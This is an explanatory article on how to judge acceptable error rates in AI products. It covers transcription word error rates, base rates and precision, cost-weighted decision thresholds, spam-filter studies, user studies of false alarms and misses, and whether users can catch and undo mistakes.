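# Acceptable error rates in AI products: when users can filter mistakes and when they cannot

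## What an accuracy figure says and what it leaves out

Artificial intelligence products that recognise speech, screen medical images or detect spam infer their outputs from patterns in data, and some of those outputs are wrong. Developers usually sum up performance as accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct. The error rate is the rest, so a system with 95% accuracy has an error rate of 5%. That percentage alone is not enough to decide whether the error rate is acceptable for release, because the same rate can be harmless in one product and ruinous in another. Much depends on filtering, that is, on whether somebody notices a wrong output and rejects or corrects it before it does harm.

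Automatic speech recognition, which converts speech into text, needs different levels of accuracy for different uses. In *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts*, Yildirim, Oh and colleagues (2023) collected 40 common AI features and asked how well each one has to work before users find it worth having. Voicemail transcripts turned out not to need high accuracy, because people skim them for the gist and can do so with one word in ten wrong. Nobody was typing up voicemails before, so the alternative to a mediocre transcript is no transcript at all. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) reported the same framework and contrasted voicemail with a court case, where the precise wording matters and only excellent performance will do. They use "AI mismatch" to mean the gap between the performance a task needs and the performance a team can realistically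 expect to get.

Yildirim and colleagues called performance excellent above 99% accuracy, good from 90% to 99% and moderate below 90%. They judged that 25 of the 40 features needed only moderate performance. The count is rough because they reached these ratings by discussion among themselves and did not measure them on users. But the ratings describe the minimum accuracy a use requires, which can't be determined from a system's accuracy figure alone.

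### How researchers score a transcript

The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate (WER). Researchers compare the machine's text with a correct reference transcript and compute

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where S is the number of words the system replaced with other words, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) gives a worked case from police body cameras: 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions against 484 reference words, which makes 157/484, or 32.4%. That is one small test on noisy audio with people talking over each other. *Using AI to Summarize US Presidential Campaign TV Advertisement Videos, 1952-2012* (2025) reports a mean of 3.5% over 120 transcripts. The two projects differ in more than background noise, so the ninefold gap is not a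 clean measurement of what noise does. It is still a good reason to ask, whenever someone quotes an accuracy figure for speech recognition, what the recordings were like.

Error rates can also depend on who is speaking. The ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, has reported error rates for Black speakers nearly double those for white speakers. If each group supplied half the words in a test, an overall rate of 6% could mean 4% for one group and 8% for the other.

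The word error rate formula gives every word the same weight. Dropping "not" from "I did not sign it" raises the error rate of a thousand-word testimony by a tenth of a percentage point, the same as dropping an "um". The formula also does not measure whether words are assigned to the right speaker. That is a separate task, called diarization, with its own error rate. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a position paper on the decline of the keyboard, puts that rate at 10–20% in spontaneous, overlapping conversation, although word error rates have fallen below 3%. The paper's figures summarise other people's benchmarks and are best read as a rough range.

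The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* (2026) reproduces a July 2026 Indiana appeal opinion in Williams v. State. The judges found typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony, an objection attributed to the bailiff, and the prosecution's closing argument attributed to the trial court. They suspected, but did not establish, that generative AI had helped produce the transcript. Word error rate does not count wrong speaker labels, so the closing argument could have had a rate of zero. The judges said the errors complicated their review but did not substantially impede it. That is plausible for mistakes like these, because a reader can see that a bailiff would not raise an objection. A wrong word that fits its sentence is much harder to notice without going back to the audio.

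The Fairfax County Circuit Court in Virginia gives unchecked machine transcripts to parties who need them, for information only, but in May 2026 it refused to release one to a writer who had been neither a party nor a witness. The judge had read the transcript and found it "replete with errors, omissions, and other inaccuracies", according to the order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial* (2026). The parties sat through the trial and can compare the text with what they remember, which an outsider cannot do. The court mentioned non-parties in particular as readers who might misunderstand what happened.

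The contrast between voicemail and court is less sharp than it seems, because many litigants, like voicemail users, would realistically have no transcript without an imperfect one. California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California* counts about 4.2 million family, probate and larger civil hearings between April 2023 and March 2026, of which 71.3% left no verbatim record. Without a record, people have trouble appealing decisions about custody or property. Stenographers' transcripts are also expensive. Mint's *The job that AI was supposed to kill needs more humans* quotes North Dakota's court administrator as saying they cost hundreds of dollars, compared with $10 for an electronic recording. In August 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled that trial courts must provide low-income civil litigants with an official record, by electronic recording if no reporter is available, according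 to California Courts Newsroom's *California Supreme Court orders electronic recording when court reporters unavailable* (2026). A recording at least lets someone check a disputed passage later.

Courts don't expect a perfect first draft from people either. Speechmatics, a company that sells speech recognition, reports that California's licensing exam for court reporters requires 97.5% accuracy at 200 words a minute, which allows five wrong words every minute. The law also makes a person responsible for the result. Indiana's appellate rules require the reporter to certify that the transcript is correct, and the Minnesota Legislative Coordinating Commission's *MN Human Oversight bill draft* would define human oversight of AI tools in court as active review, verification and certification by qualified staff. An error rate that would disqualify an unchecked transcript may be acceptable in a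 draft that a competent person corrects against the recording.

### Rare cases and false alarms

Many products look for something uncommon, such as a fraudulent payment or a tumour, and flag the cases where they detect it. A false positive is a case the product flags by mistake, and a false negative is one it should have flagged but missed. The number of each depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases that should be flagged.

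A hypothetical detector is right on 99% of real cases and 99% of ordinary ones. It examines 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real, a base rate of 0.1%.

| | Real cases | Ordinary cases | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector flags the case | 99 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,098 |
| Detector does not flag it | 1 (false negative) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

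Three measures come out of this table:

- Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, is (99 + 98,901)/100,000 = 99%.
- Recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags, is 99/100 = 99%.
- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 99/1,098, or about 9%.

Someone who works through the flags will find about ten false alarms for every real case, even though the detector performs as described. There are 999 times as many ordinary cases as real ones, so the 1% of ordinary cases it wrongly flags far outnumber the 99% of real cases it catches.

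The general relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f},$$

where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of ordinary cases that the detector wrongly flags. With r at 99% and f at 1%, precision is 9% at a base rate of 0.1%, 50% at a base rate of 1%, and about 92% at 10%. On a test set with equal numbers of real and ordinary cases it is 99%. Accuracy is 99% in every one of these settings. So a team that tests on a balanced sample can truthfully report 99% for accuracy, precision and recall alike, release the product where real cases are one in a thousand, and find that about nine flags in ten are wrong.

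A program that never flags anything would be more accurate than the working detector. It would miss all 100 real cases but get the other 99,900 right, for an accuracy of 99.9%. Its recall would be zero, and its precision would be undefined because it flags nothing.

A developer can trade one kind of mistake for the other. Most detectors give each case a confidence score and flag the case, or act on it, when the score is above a threshold. Suppose that with a stricter threshold the detector catches 90 of the 100 real cases and raises only 100 false alarms. Precision rises to 90/190, about 47%, but the detector misses nine more cases than before. This is probably a better product for most purposes. Yet it makes 110 mistakes (10 misses and 100 false alarms), while the useless program that never flags anything makes 100 and so still has higher accuracy.

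Accuracy counts misses and false alarms as equally bad. If a false alarm wastes ten seconds of a reviewer's time and a miss leads to a death, 9% precision may be well worth accepting. If each flag automatically freezes a bank account, the same detector wrongly freezes the accounts of 999 people to catch 99 offenders. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and on whether someone reviews a flag before it takes effect.

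### Brooks's claim about successful products

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2021) that just about every successful deployment of AI either has a person somewhere in the loop or operates where failure would do very little harm. His examples were two robots from iRobot, the company he co-founded. A mistake by a Roomba vacuum cleaner leaves some dust on the floor, but a mistake by a robot that helps soldiers dispose of bombs could get someone killed, so a person supervises the bomb-disposal robot.

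Brooks bases his claim on his experience building robots and offers no count of deployments to support it. The survey by Yildirim and colleagues fits the claim reasonably well, since most of the features they collected remain useful despite frequent errors. But they picked features that were already common in products, so their survey cannot show how many products failed despite having a person in the loop. Brooks's claim is also about what successful products have in common, which does not imply that adding a person makes a product successful.

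The wording has also changed over the years. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, a later post on his site, Brooks says that "most" successful deployments have a human somewhere in the loop, and he leaves out the case where failure has only minor consequences. He now uses the Roomba as an example of human help, because its owner picks it up by the handle when it gets stuck, so the same machine has illustrated both halves of the original claim. The loop has also expanded to include search engine users, who choose among the results, and remote staff whom the customer never sees. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, a post from March 2023, Brooks even counts the person who looks at a machine-made picture. With a loop this broad, it is hard to think of a product with nobody in it, and the claim comes close to being true by definition.

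A narrower version of the claim would be disproved by a product that succeeded where mistakes do serious damage and nobody can step in first. Driverless taxis are an obvious candidate. In a 2026 review of his old predictions, Brooks agreed to include services in which a remote operator can intervene, though he noted that he had originally meant "really driverless". Whether such an operator counts as filtering depends on the mistake. A remote operator can free a car stuck behind a delivery van but is unlikely to prevent a collision half a second away. "A person in the loop" is therefore too vague a description to base a release on until someone has established which mistakes that person can catch in time to prevent harm.

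### What to ask about a mistake

To judge whether an error rate is acceptable, someone has to find out the consequences of a typical mistake and of the worst plausible one. A mistake in a voicemail transcript usually causes a moment of confusion and a second listen, while a mistake in a custody hearing transcript may give a false account of what a parent said.

An accuracy figure also doesn't show who is harmed by a system's mistakes, and those people are often not the ones who benefit from the system. In the Fairfax case, the writer would have gained a transcript, while the court was concerned for the children, who had no say in the request. A developer who asks only whether users are satisfied will miss harm to other people.

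Noticing a mistake depends on knowledge as much as attention. In the 2023 post, Brooks recounts asking ChatGPT how to make an old piece of his software run on a Mac with Apple's newer M1 processor. It gave him several fluent paragraphs that named the M1 but were accurate only for the previous type of processor. He recognised the error at once because the answer described what he had been doing for more than ten years. A less experienced programmer would have had little basis for spotting it. Brooks warns that these systems are dangerous when people do not know that they are supposed to be in the loop.

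An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether anyone can undo a mistake once they notice it. The voicemail user can still play the original message. A court can correct a transcript if it kept the audio and someone raises the error while an appeal is open. After that, a correct transcript may no longer help the person who lost.

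## Working out the precision a product needs

Anyone who can estimate how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other can calculate how sure a system should be before it flags a case, and the lowest precision at which the product is worth having. The unit of harm can be money, time or the severity of an illness, as long as it is the same for both kinds of mistake.

### From costs to a threshold

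Suppose a false positive is λ (lambda) times as costly as a false negative, and the system puts the probability that a case is real at p. Flagging the case is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so with the cost of a false negative as the unit, flagging costs λ(1 − p) on average. Leaving the case alone costs p on average. Flagging is cheaper when λ(1 − p) < p, which means when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

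The threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad, 90% if a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, and 10% if the reverse is true.

The flags do more good than harm only if their precision P is above the same fraction, λ/(1 + λ). Out of 100 flags, 100P prevent a miss and 100(1 − P) are false alarms, each λ times as harmful as a miss, so the flags are a net gain only if P > λ(1 − P). The hypothetical detector in the previous section, with 99 real cases among 1,098 flags, meets this condition only if a miss does more than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Even then its threshold may be wrong, because the flags can be a net gain overall while a group of doubtful ones does more harm than good.

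Correct decisions can have costs and benefits too. The computer scientist Charles Elkan covers them in the general form of the threshold, which he derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001):

$$p^* = \frac{c_{10}-c_{00}}{(c_{10}-c_{00})+(c_{01}-c_{11})}$$

The first subscript is what the system does (1 for flagging, 0 for not flagging) and the second is the truth (1 for a real case, 0 for an ordinary one). c₁₀ is the cost of a false positive, c₀₁ is the cost of a false negative, and c₁₁ and c₀₀ are the costs of correct decisions. If c₁₁ and c₀₀ are both zero, the formula reduces to λ/(1 + λ).

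Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys a customer. Approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment if it is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. It should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment even when the payment is 95% likely to be legitimate. If the bank used a single λ for the whole product, it would make the wrong decision on many of these payments.

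Bookkeeping mistakes with costs are easy to make. A well-known set of German credit data comes with a cost of 1 for refusing a good borrower, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan calls this incoherent, because refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The error doesn't change the threshold, which is one in six (17%) either way, because the formula uses only the difference in cost between refusing and accepting the same kind of applicant. But a bank that counted the profit on a good loan twice, as a gain from lending and as a loss from refusing, would raise its threshold to 29%. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, still uses this dataset and the five-to-one cost to show that the library's default threshold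 of 50% is probably not the best one for the task.

The formula also assumes the system is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases it rates as 90% likely are real. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) sets the same condition. Some methods are badly calibrated. Naive Bayes, which treats every clue as independent, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks cases in the right order. Elkan recommends finding the threshold for such a method by testing on real data.

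A change in the base rate also makes a model's probabilities inaccurate. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a correction for models trained on equal numbers of real and ordinary cases. If real cases are four times as common as ordinary ones after release, a 50% threshold should drop to 20%. By the same rule, if there are 999 ordinary cases for every real one, the 50% threshold should rise to 99.9%.

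### A spam filter judged three ways

An early study of spam filtering shows how much the answer can depend on λ. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) tested a naive Bayes filter on 2,893 messages: 2,412 legitimate messages from a moderated linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages (16.6%) that the first author had received. They used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the messages into ten parts and testing the filter on each part after training it on the other nine. They also varied the number of words the filter looked at from 50 to 700, and tried it with and without reducing words to their base form ("earning" to "earn") and dropping the 100 most common English words.

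They judged the filter under three values of λ:

- λ = 999 if the filter deletes the mail it blocks. An earlier study of spam filtering had used this value, and it treats one lost legitimate message as being as bad as 999 spam messages in the inbox.
- λ = 9 if the filter returns blocked mail and asks the sender to resend it to a private, unfiltered address. The request would include a riddle, such as naming the capital of France, to keep out spammers' software. Resending takes more work than deleting one spam message by hand.
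- λ = 1 if the filter does the same but the recipient does not care about the sender's extra work.

To compare the filter with having no filter at all, the researchers used the total cost ratio (TCR):

$$\mathrm{TCR} = \frac{N_S}{\lambda\, n_{L\to S} + n_{S\to L}}$$

The numerator is the number of spam messages, all of which the user would have to delete by hand without a filter. The denominator is the cost of the filter's mistakes, where n_{L→S} is the number of legitimate messages it blocks and n_{S→L} is the number of spam messages it lets through. A TCR of 4 means that the filter cuts the total cost to a quarter. If the TCR is below 1, the user is better off without the filter. The TCR is above 1 exactly when precision is above λ/(1 + λ).

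The table shows the best results, with message counts worked out from the published percentages.

| λ | Legitimate messages blocked | Spam let through | Precision | TCR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 83 | 99.49% | 5.66 |
| 9 | 2 | 104 | 99.47% | 3.94 |
| 999, words in base form | 0 | 175 | 100% | 2.86 |
| 999, words as written | 2 | 126 | 99.43% | 0.23 |

(The published 2.86 appears to come from dividing rounded percentages. The message counts give about 2.75.)

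The filter blocks two legitimate messages in three of the four rows. At λ = 9 they add 18 to the cost, but at λ = 999 they add 1,998, about four times the cost of receiving all the spam. Even one blocked message would make the filter worse than having no filter. The filter got a TCR above 1 at λ = 999 only when it used exactly 300 words, and in a second experiment only when it trained on all the available data. A user would be unlikely to hit that setting, and Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that at λ = 999 the filter was "not safe enough to use". The test was also small for this standard. A filter that catches 306 spam messages, as the best one did, breaks even at λ = 999 only if it blocks fewer than about one legitimate message in 7,900, and the test had only 2,412 legitimate messages.

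The chance to resend blocked mail was enough to make an unusable filter useful, even though the filter got no better at recognising spam. For many products, making mistakes easy to correct may take less work than cutting a low error rate by another factor of ten.

However, the researchers never tested the resending scheme, and λ = 9 assumes that every sender cooperates. If a sender ignores the request, the message is lost and λ for that message goes back up to 999. Given the results in the λ = 9 row, the filter would be worse than no filter if about 18% of senders never resent their mail. That seems plausible, because nobody may be reading the replies to an automated booking confirmation. A team that relies on a fallback like this has to measure how often it works.

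The companion paper *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, 2000) considered a filter that only marks suspected spam and leaves it in the inbox. It set λ at 1 for this case because neither mistake is much worse than the other. It also compared naive Bayes with two other filters on the same messages. One of these, the hand-written keyword patterns in Microsoft's Outlook 2000, had a precision of about 88%. That was well above the 50% needed for marking mail (TCR 1.84) but slightly below the 90% needed for returning mail to senders (TCR 0.93). For deleting mail, the patterns' TCR was 0.02.

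The other filter compared each new message with similar past ones. At λ = 999, one version of it did better than no filter across several neighbouring settings, so Androutsopoulos and colleagues considered it more viable for deleting mail, if carefully configured. "Not safe enough" therefore applies to the first filter, not to automatic deletion in general.

The results also depend on how much of the mail is spam. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) ran the Outlook patterns on 1,099 personal messages, 44% of them spam, and got a precision of about 95%, which would be enough for returning mail to senders. The patterns were no better at recognising legitimate mail than before, but there was less legitimate mail to misclassify. Spam and spam filters have changed a lot since 2000, so these percentages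 are a poor guide to how a current product would perform, but the method of judging it is the same.

### How people weigh the two kinds of mistake

In the spam studies, the researchers chose λ for users. *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) introduced a way to ask users directly. Participants read a description of a product and then up to 16 scenarios, which combined four levels of precision with four levels of recall, from 50% to 100%. The scenarios gave counts because people reason better with counts than with percentages. In one, the participant had used a clothes dryer ten times in three months. An electricity monitor had recognised eight of those uses and had twice reported the dryer when a different appliance was running. Participants rated whether the accuracy was acceptable, whether the system would be useful and whether they would start using it.

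Kay and colleagues used the answers of 50 people to estimate a weight, α, that runs from 0 if people care only about recall to 1 if they care only about precision. For the electricity monitor and an app that locates colleagues at work, α was 0.49, so people cared about the two almost equally. For a third product, a home alarm that texts the owner when a stranger enters, α was 0.30 in one group of participants and 0.42 in the other, so people would put up with some false alarms to catch more intruders. When the second group considered an alarm that calls the police instead, α rose to 0.53. The detector was the same, and only the consequence of a false alarm had changed. The increase is statistically credible, but the estimate is rough, and the increase could be as small as 0.01.

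This α differs from λ because it weighs two percentages, while λ compares the harm of two individual mistakes. The survey is probably more useful for deciding which kind of mistake to reduce than for setting a pass mark. When Kay and colleagues checked it on 22 users of weather forecasts in Seattle, its predictions of how people rated their real forecasts were off by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.09 for guessing the middle rating every time. People were also more tolerant of their real forecasts than of imaginary ones with the same accuracy.

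Asking people about a product they have just tried avoids some of this. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) had people handle 20 emails with an assistant that highlighted requests for meetings and offered a shortcut for scheduling them. They tested two versions, each of which was right about 10 emails. One made eight false positives and two false negatives, and the other made the reverse. The researchers expected, as practitioners generally do, that people would prefer the version with fewer false positives.

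The 325 participants included in the analysis preferred the version that missed fewer meeting requests. They rated its accuracy at 7.1 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the version with fewer false positives, although both were right half the time. They were also more willing to accept it, at 5.65 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest the reason is that a user can ignore a wrong highlight at a glance but has to find a missed request and enter the meeting by hand, though they did not test this explanation separately.

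The comparison was also not entirely fair. Judging by the published counts, the group with the less popular version had more scheduling to do, with 13 real meeting requests compared with 7 for the other group. Still, the study is good evidence against a blanket rule that users prefer high precision. The researchers do not recommend the opposite rule, and they note that in cases like cancer screening, the severity of the consequences matters more than the user's workload.

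People also judge mistakes of the same type very differently depending on the circumstances. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people image sequences from railway tracks in which a simulated AI highlighted the people it detected, and asked them to rate its performance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95 when the AI highlighted everyone, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain view. Location made a bigger difference. When the AI missed hard-to-see people, the average rating was 36 if they were on the track close to the train and 82 if they were far away and off the track.

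Participants knew that the AI was designed only to detect people and could not judge danger, so Müller treats the effect of location as a mismatch between what people expected and what the system was for. That is fair for grading the detector. But for deciding whether to release the train, the participants were right to care where the missed person was standing, because only some of these misses can kill somebody. A safety team could weight the misses differently, as in Elkan's example of card payments.

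The ratings are an unreliable guide to the harm errors cause for other reasons too. Participants rated the AI much the same whether it missed someone in three images out of ten or in all ten, although a person detected late has a better chance than one never detected. They also came from a university's participant pool and were not railway safety assessors.

### When the costs are guesses

Nobody measured either of the λ values used in the spam studies, 999 and 9, and in most products λ is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table shows how an error of that size changes the threshold.

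| λ used | Threshold | Threshold if the true λ is ten times lower | Threshold if the true λ is ten times higher |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 9 | 90% | 47% | 98.9% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.99% |

In the last row, the acceptable risk that a flag is wrong falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, which may make a feasible product impossible. This change is easy to miss because the threshold appears to move less than in the other rows.

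How much a wrong threshold matters depends on how many cases score between it and the right one. When Androutsopoulos and colleagues raised the threshold from 50% to 90%, their best filter still blocked two legitimate messages and let through only 21 more spam messages. Naive Bayes gives most messages a score near 0 or 1, so relatively few fall between the two thresholds.

A team that cannot agree on λ can calculate the value at which the product breaks even, which is the number of real cases it catches divided by the number of false alarms. With the 50% threshold, the spam filter caught 398 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones, so it is worth having as long as λ is below 199. If the team's best guess is 9, the true figure could be twenty times higher without changing the decision. If the best guess is 999, the team would reject the filter, but a true figure ten times lower would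 justify approving it, so the estimate needs more work. The break-even value is also uncertain because it depends on only two blocked legitimate messages. If there had been six, it would have been 66.

*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) handles the problem in a similar way. It was uncertain how many times as bad it was to flag a good edit as to miss an act of vandalism, so the paper tries ratios from 1 to 50. Above 30, the best threshold was so high that the detector would flag nothing. To use this result, Wikipedia's editors would only have had to decide whether the ratio was above 30, in which case the detector was no use to them.

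Every threshold t implies a λ of t/(1 − t), even if nobody chose it, so a team that keeps the usual default of 50% is treating both mistakes as equally bad. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) describes a method for setting thresholds without being given costs, but the equivalent cost can still be calculated afterwards. Someone who finds it hard to choose λ directly can start with a threshold, calculate the λ it implies, and check whether that value seems reasonable.

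It is best to do these calculations early. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021) proposes judging a project's difficulty by estimating the lowest performance that would meet the business's objectives. If even the most favourable plausible λ requires a precision of 99.9% and comparable systems get 95%, the team may be better off changing what happens after a mistake.

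### Who should set λ

In the spam study, λ fell from 9 to 1 when the recipient stopped caring about the sender's time. The best filter's TCR rose from 3.94 to 5.66, partly because the lower threshold let less spam through and partly because the new calculation left out work that senders still had to do. The filter was worth having in both cases, so the omission didn't change the decision to use it, but leaving out such work can get a harmful product approved.

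The detector that freezes 999 innocent people's bank accounts to catch 99 offenders breaks even if a missed offender costs about ten times as much as a wrongly frozen account. If the bank counts a wrongful freeze as a $20 phone call, the detector looks like a good investment when a missed offender costs the bank more than about $200. But a customer who can't pay the rent that week may lose hundreds of dollars and face a dispute with the landlord. At $500 per wrongful freeze, a missed offender would have to cost more than about $5,000 to justify the detector.

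Surveys of users can have the same gap. Kay and colleagues asked people to imagine having the alarm in their own homes, but did not ask police officers how many false calls they would accept. The people who suffer from false positives should not set λ alone either. A person whose account the bank wrongly froze might reasonably want the detector switched off, but offenders might want that too, and undetected fraud would harm its victims.

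A sensible minimum is to calculate the verdict twice, first counting only losses to the company and its users, then counting losses to everyone affected. If the two verdicts agree, the product team can probably set λ itself. If the product passes only when other people's losses are left out, someone who also answers to those people, such as a regulator or a court, should make the decision, and the team should have to publish the λ it used. Even if the product passes both times, most of the losses may fall on a few people who get nothing in return. A favourable total doesn't give them a reason to accept those losses, and they may be owed compensation or a quick way to undo the mistake.

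## Judging whether users can catch and correct a mistake

The spam filter relied on senders to resend blocked mail. Most products rely on users to notice and correct wrong outputs. How easily users can do this, if they can at all, often depends as much on the kind of mistake as on the product. A team should therefore list the mistakes it expects and apply five tests to each.

### Five tests

1. The mistake is visible in the output. A misspelt word in a voicemail transcript passes. A well-formed sentence that nobody spoke fails. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, give the example of a speaker telling a story about a cat in a tree. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, transcribed the speaker's words correctly and then added "That's my daughter."
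2. The user knows the right answer, or can check the output for less than it would cost to do the task without the system. Course designers at the language-learning company Duolingo pass when they have a language model write ten practice sentences and keep the best three. A lawyer who has ChatGPT draft a legal motion fails, because checking every citation and argument uses up the time the draft saved, as Saxena and colleagues point out.
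3. There is time to act. A benefits office that checks a case before it sends the money passes. The supervisor of a stock-trading program that places orders within milliseconds fails.
4. Someone can undo the result. A listener can skip a song that Spotify was wrong to recommend. Police can release a man they arrested because of a false face match, but they can't give him back the time he spent in custody.
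5. The person who sees the output is the one it would harm, or has a reason to protect that person. A patient reading a doctor's notes passes. Some employers use software that ranks job applicants from machine transcripts of their video interviews. An applicant may never see the transcript, and a recruiter with plenty of other candidates has little reason to look for mistakes in it.

A team can rely on users to filter a mistake only if it passes all five tests. Deaf people who read captions, for example, have good reason to want them to be right, but they can't compare them with the speech. Christian Vogler, a deaf researcher at Gallaudet University, made this point in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation of Whisper. The tests for time and for undoing allow some flexibility, since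 a user doesn't need to act quickly if the result can be reversed for months.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because a false statement gives the reader something to check. If the summary of a medical visit lists a drug that the patient doesn't take, the doctor or the patient may notice it while reading. If the summary leaves out an allergy, every line in it is still true, so the reader has to remember the allergy unprompted or go through the whole source again, which takes about as long as writing the summary.

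Some omissions leave no trace in the source either. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a hypothetical tool for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. The tool would read each case file and flag possible mistakes for staff to check before the state pays. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their overpayments and underpayments total 6% or more. In the simulation, 27 states (counting the District of Columbia as one) started at or above that limit, and checking the tool's flags brought 19 of them below it.

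Chohlas-Wood assumed that the tool could detect a wage that a caseworker had copied wrongly from a payslip, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. When he raised the share of detectable errors that the tool flagged from 80% to 100%, 21 of the 27 states fell below the limit. When he kept that share at 80% but assumed the tool could also detect unreported and withheld information, all 27 did. These results depend on assumptions about software whose performance is unproven, but they suggest that getting the missing information would reduce errors more than reading the file more carefully.

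Designers can turn some omissions into statements that a reader can check. If a medical summary always has a line for allergies, even when the line is "none mentioned", a doctor or patient who knows of an allergy can see that it was left out.

### The error rate that remains

The five tests show whether filtering is possible, and some simple arithmetic shows how much it helps. Let e be the raw error rate, c the catch rate (the share of mistakes that people notice) and u the share of caught mistakes that they can still undo. Out of every 100 outputs, 100e are wrong, and people notice 100ec of those and put right 100ecu. The residual error rate is therefore

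$$e - ecu = e(1 - cu).$$

If the residual error rate has to stay at or below 0.1%, the highest acceptable raw error rate is 0.1%/(1 − cu).

| Mistakes caught (c) | Caught mistakes undone (u) | Highest acceptable raw error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | n/a | 0.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 1% |
| 99% | 100% | 10% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.92% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.53% |

People who catch 99% of mistakes but can undo only 90% of those correct about 89% overall, slightly fewer than people who catch 90% and can undo them all. When a product relies on users to correct nearly every mistake, a guessed catch rate is not good enough, because a small shortfall can multiply the errors that remain. If a team releases a product with a 10% raw error rate because it expects users to catch and undo 99% of mistakes, and they manage only 95%, the residual error rate is 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit.

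The SNAP simulation shows why detection and correction are separate factors. Caseworkers and applicants make most of the mistakes there, and the AI is part of the filter, but the share of errors corrected is still the detection rate multiplied by the correction rate. The tool flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors get corrected. Lowering either rate to 60% cuts that share to 48% and reduces the number of states that get below the limit from 19 to 17. Raising either rate to 100% increases the number of states to 21.

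Detection and correction are no longer interchangeable when there is a second check. Chohlas-Wood also simulated a combined approach in which staff then search the files the tool didn't flag. This brings 26 states below the limit. With detection at 60%, it still brings 25 below, because staff may find what the tool missed. With correction at 60%, the number falls to 24, because staff don't search flagged files again, even if the reviewer handled the flag badly.

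An average catch rate can also hide which mistakes users miss. Suppose half of a system's mistakes are obvious and half are plausible, and users catch all of the obvious ones but only a fifth of the plausible ones. They catch 60% overall, but every mistake they miss is plausible. The formula also leaves out the errors users introduce when they "correct" outputs that were already right.

### When checking costs more than it saves

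Checking takes time for every output, including the correct ones. Let k be the time it takes to check an output, r the time it takes to repair a mistake, and H the harm done by a mistake that nobody corrects, expressed as an equivalent amount of time. The average cost of an output that someone checks is

$$k + ecu\,r + e(1-cu)H.$$

Without any checking, it is eH. Checking therefore pays only if k is less than ecu(H − r).

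Suppose an office uses AI to draft letters that take 10 minutes each to write by hand. One draft in ten contains a mistake. An employee can check a draft in 4 minutes and catches 90% of mistakes, and each letter with a caught mistake takes 10 minutes to rewrite. Checking and rewriting therefore take an average of 4.9 minutes per letter and reduce the share sent with a mistake from 10% to 1%. If the harm from a mistake is equivalent to less than about 54 minutes of work, the office should send the drafts unchecked. Between 54 minutes and 8.5 hours, it should check every draft. Above 8.5 hours, it should go back to writing the letters by hand.

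If the check took 9.5 minutes, a checked draft would take 10.4 minutes, which is longer than writing the letter. The lawyer with the ChatGPT motion is in this position. The comparison assumes that employees never make mistakes in letters they write themselves. If they make a mistake in 1% of those letters, drafts with a 4-minute check are better than letters they write themselves, however much harm a mistake does.

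Checking is harder to justify when a system is more accurate. If only one draft in a hundred had a mistake, a 4-minute check would be worthwhile only if the mistake would cause harm equivalent to losing more than about 7.6 hours. So a user who stops checking a fairly accurate system may be acting sensibly, at least if the user would bear the harm. If someone else would bear it, the user saves 4 minutes by putting that person at risk.

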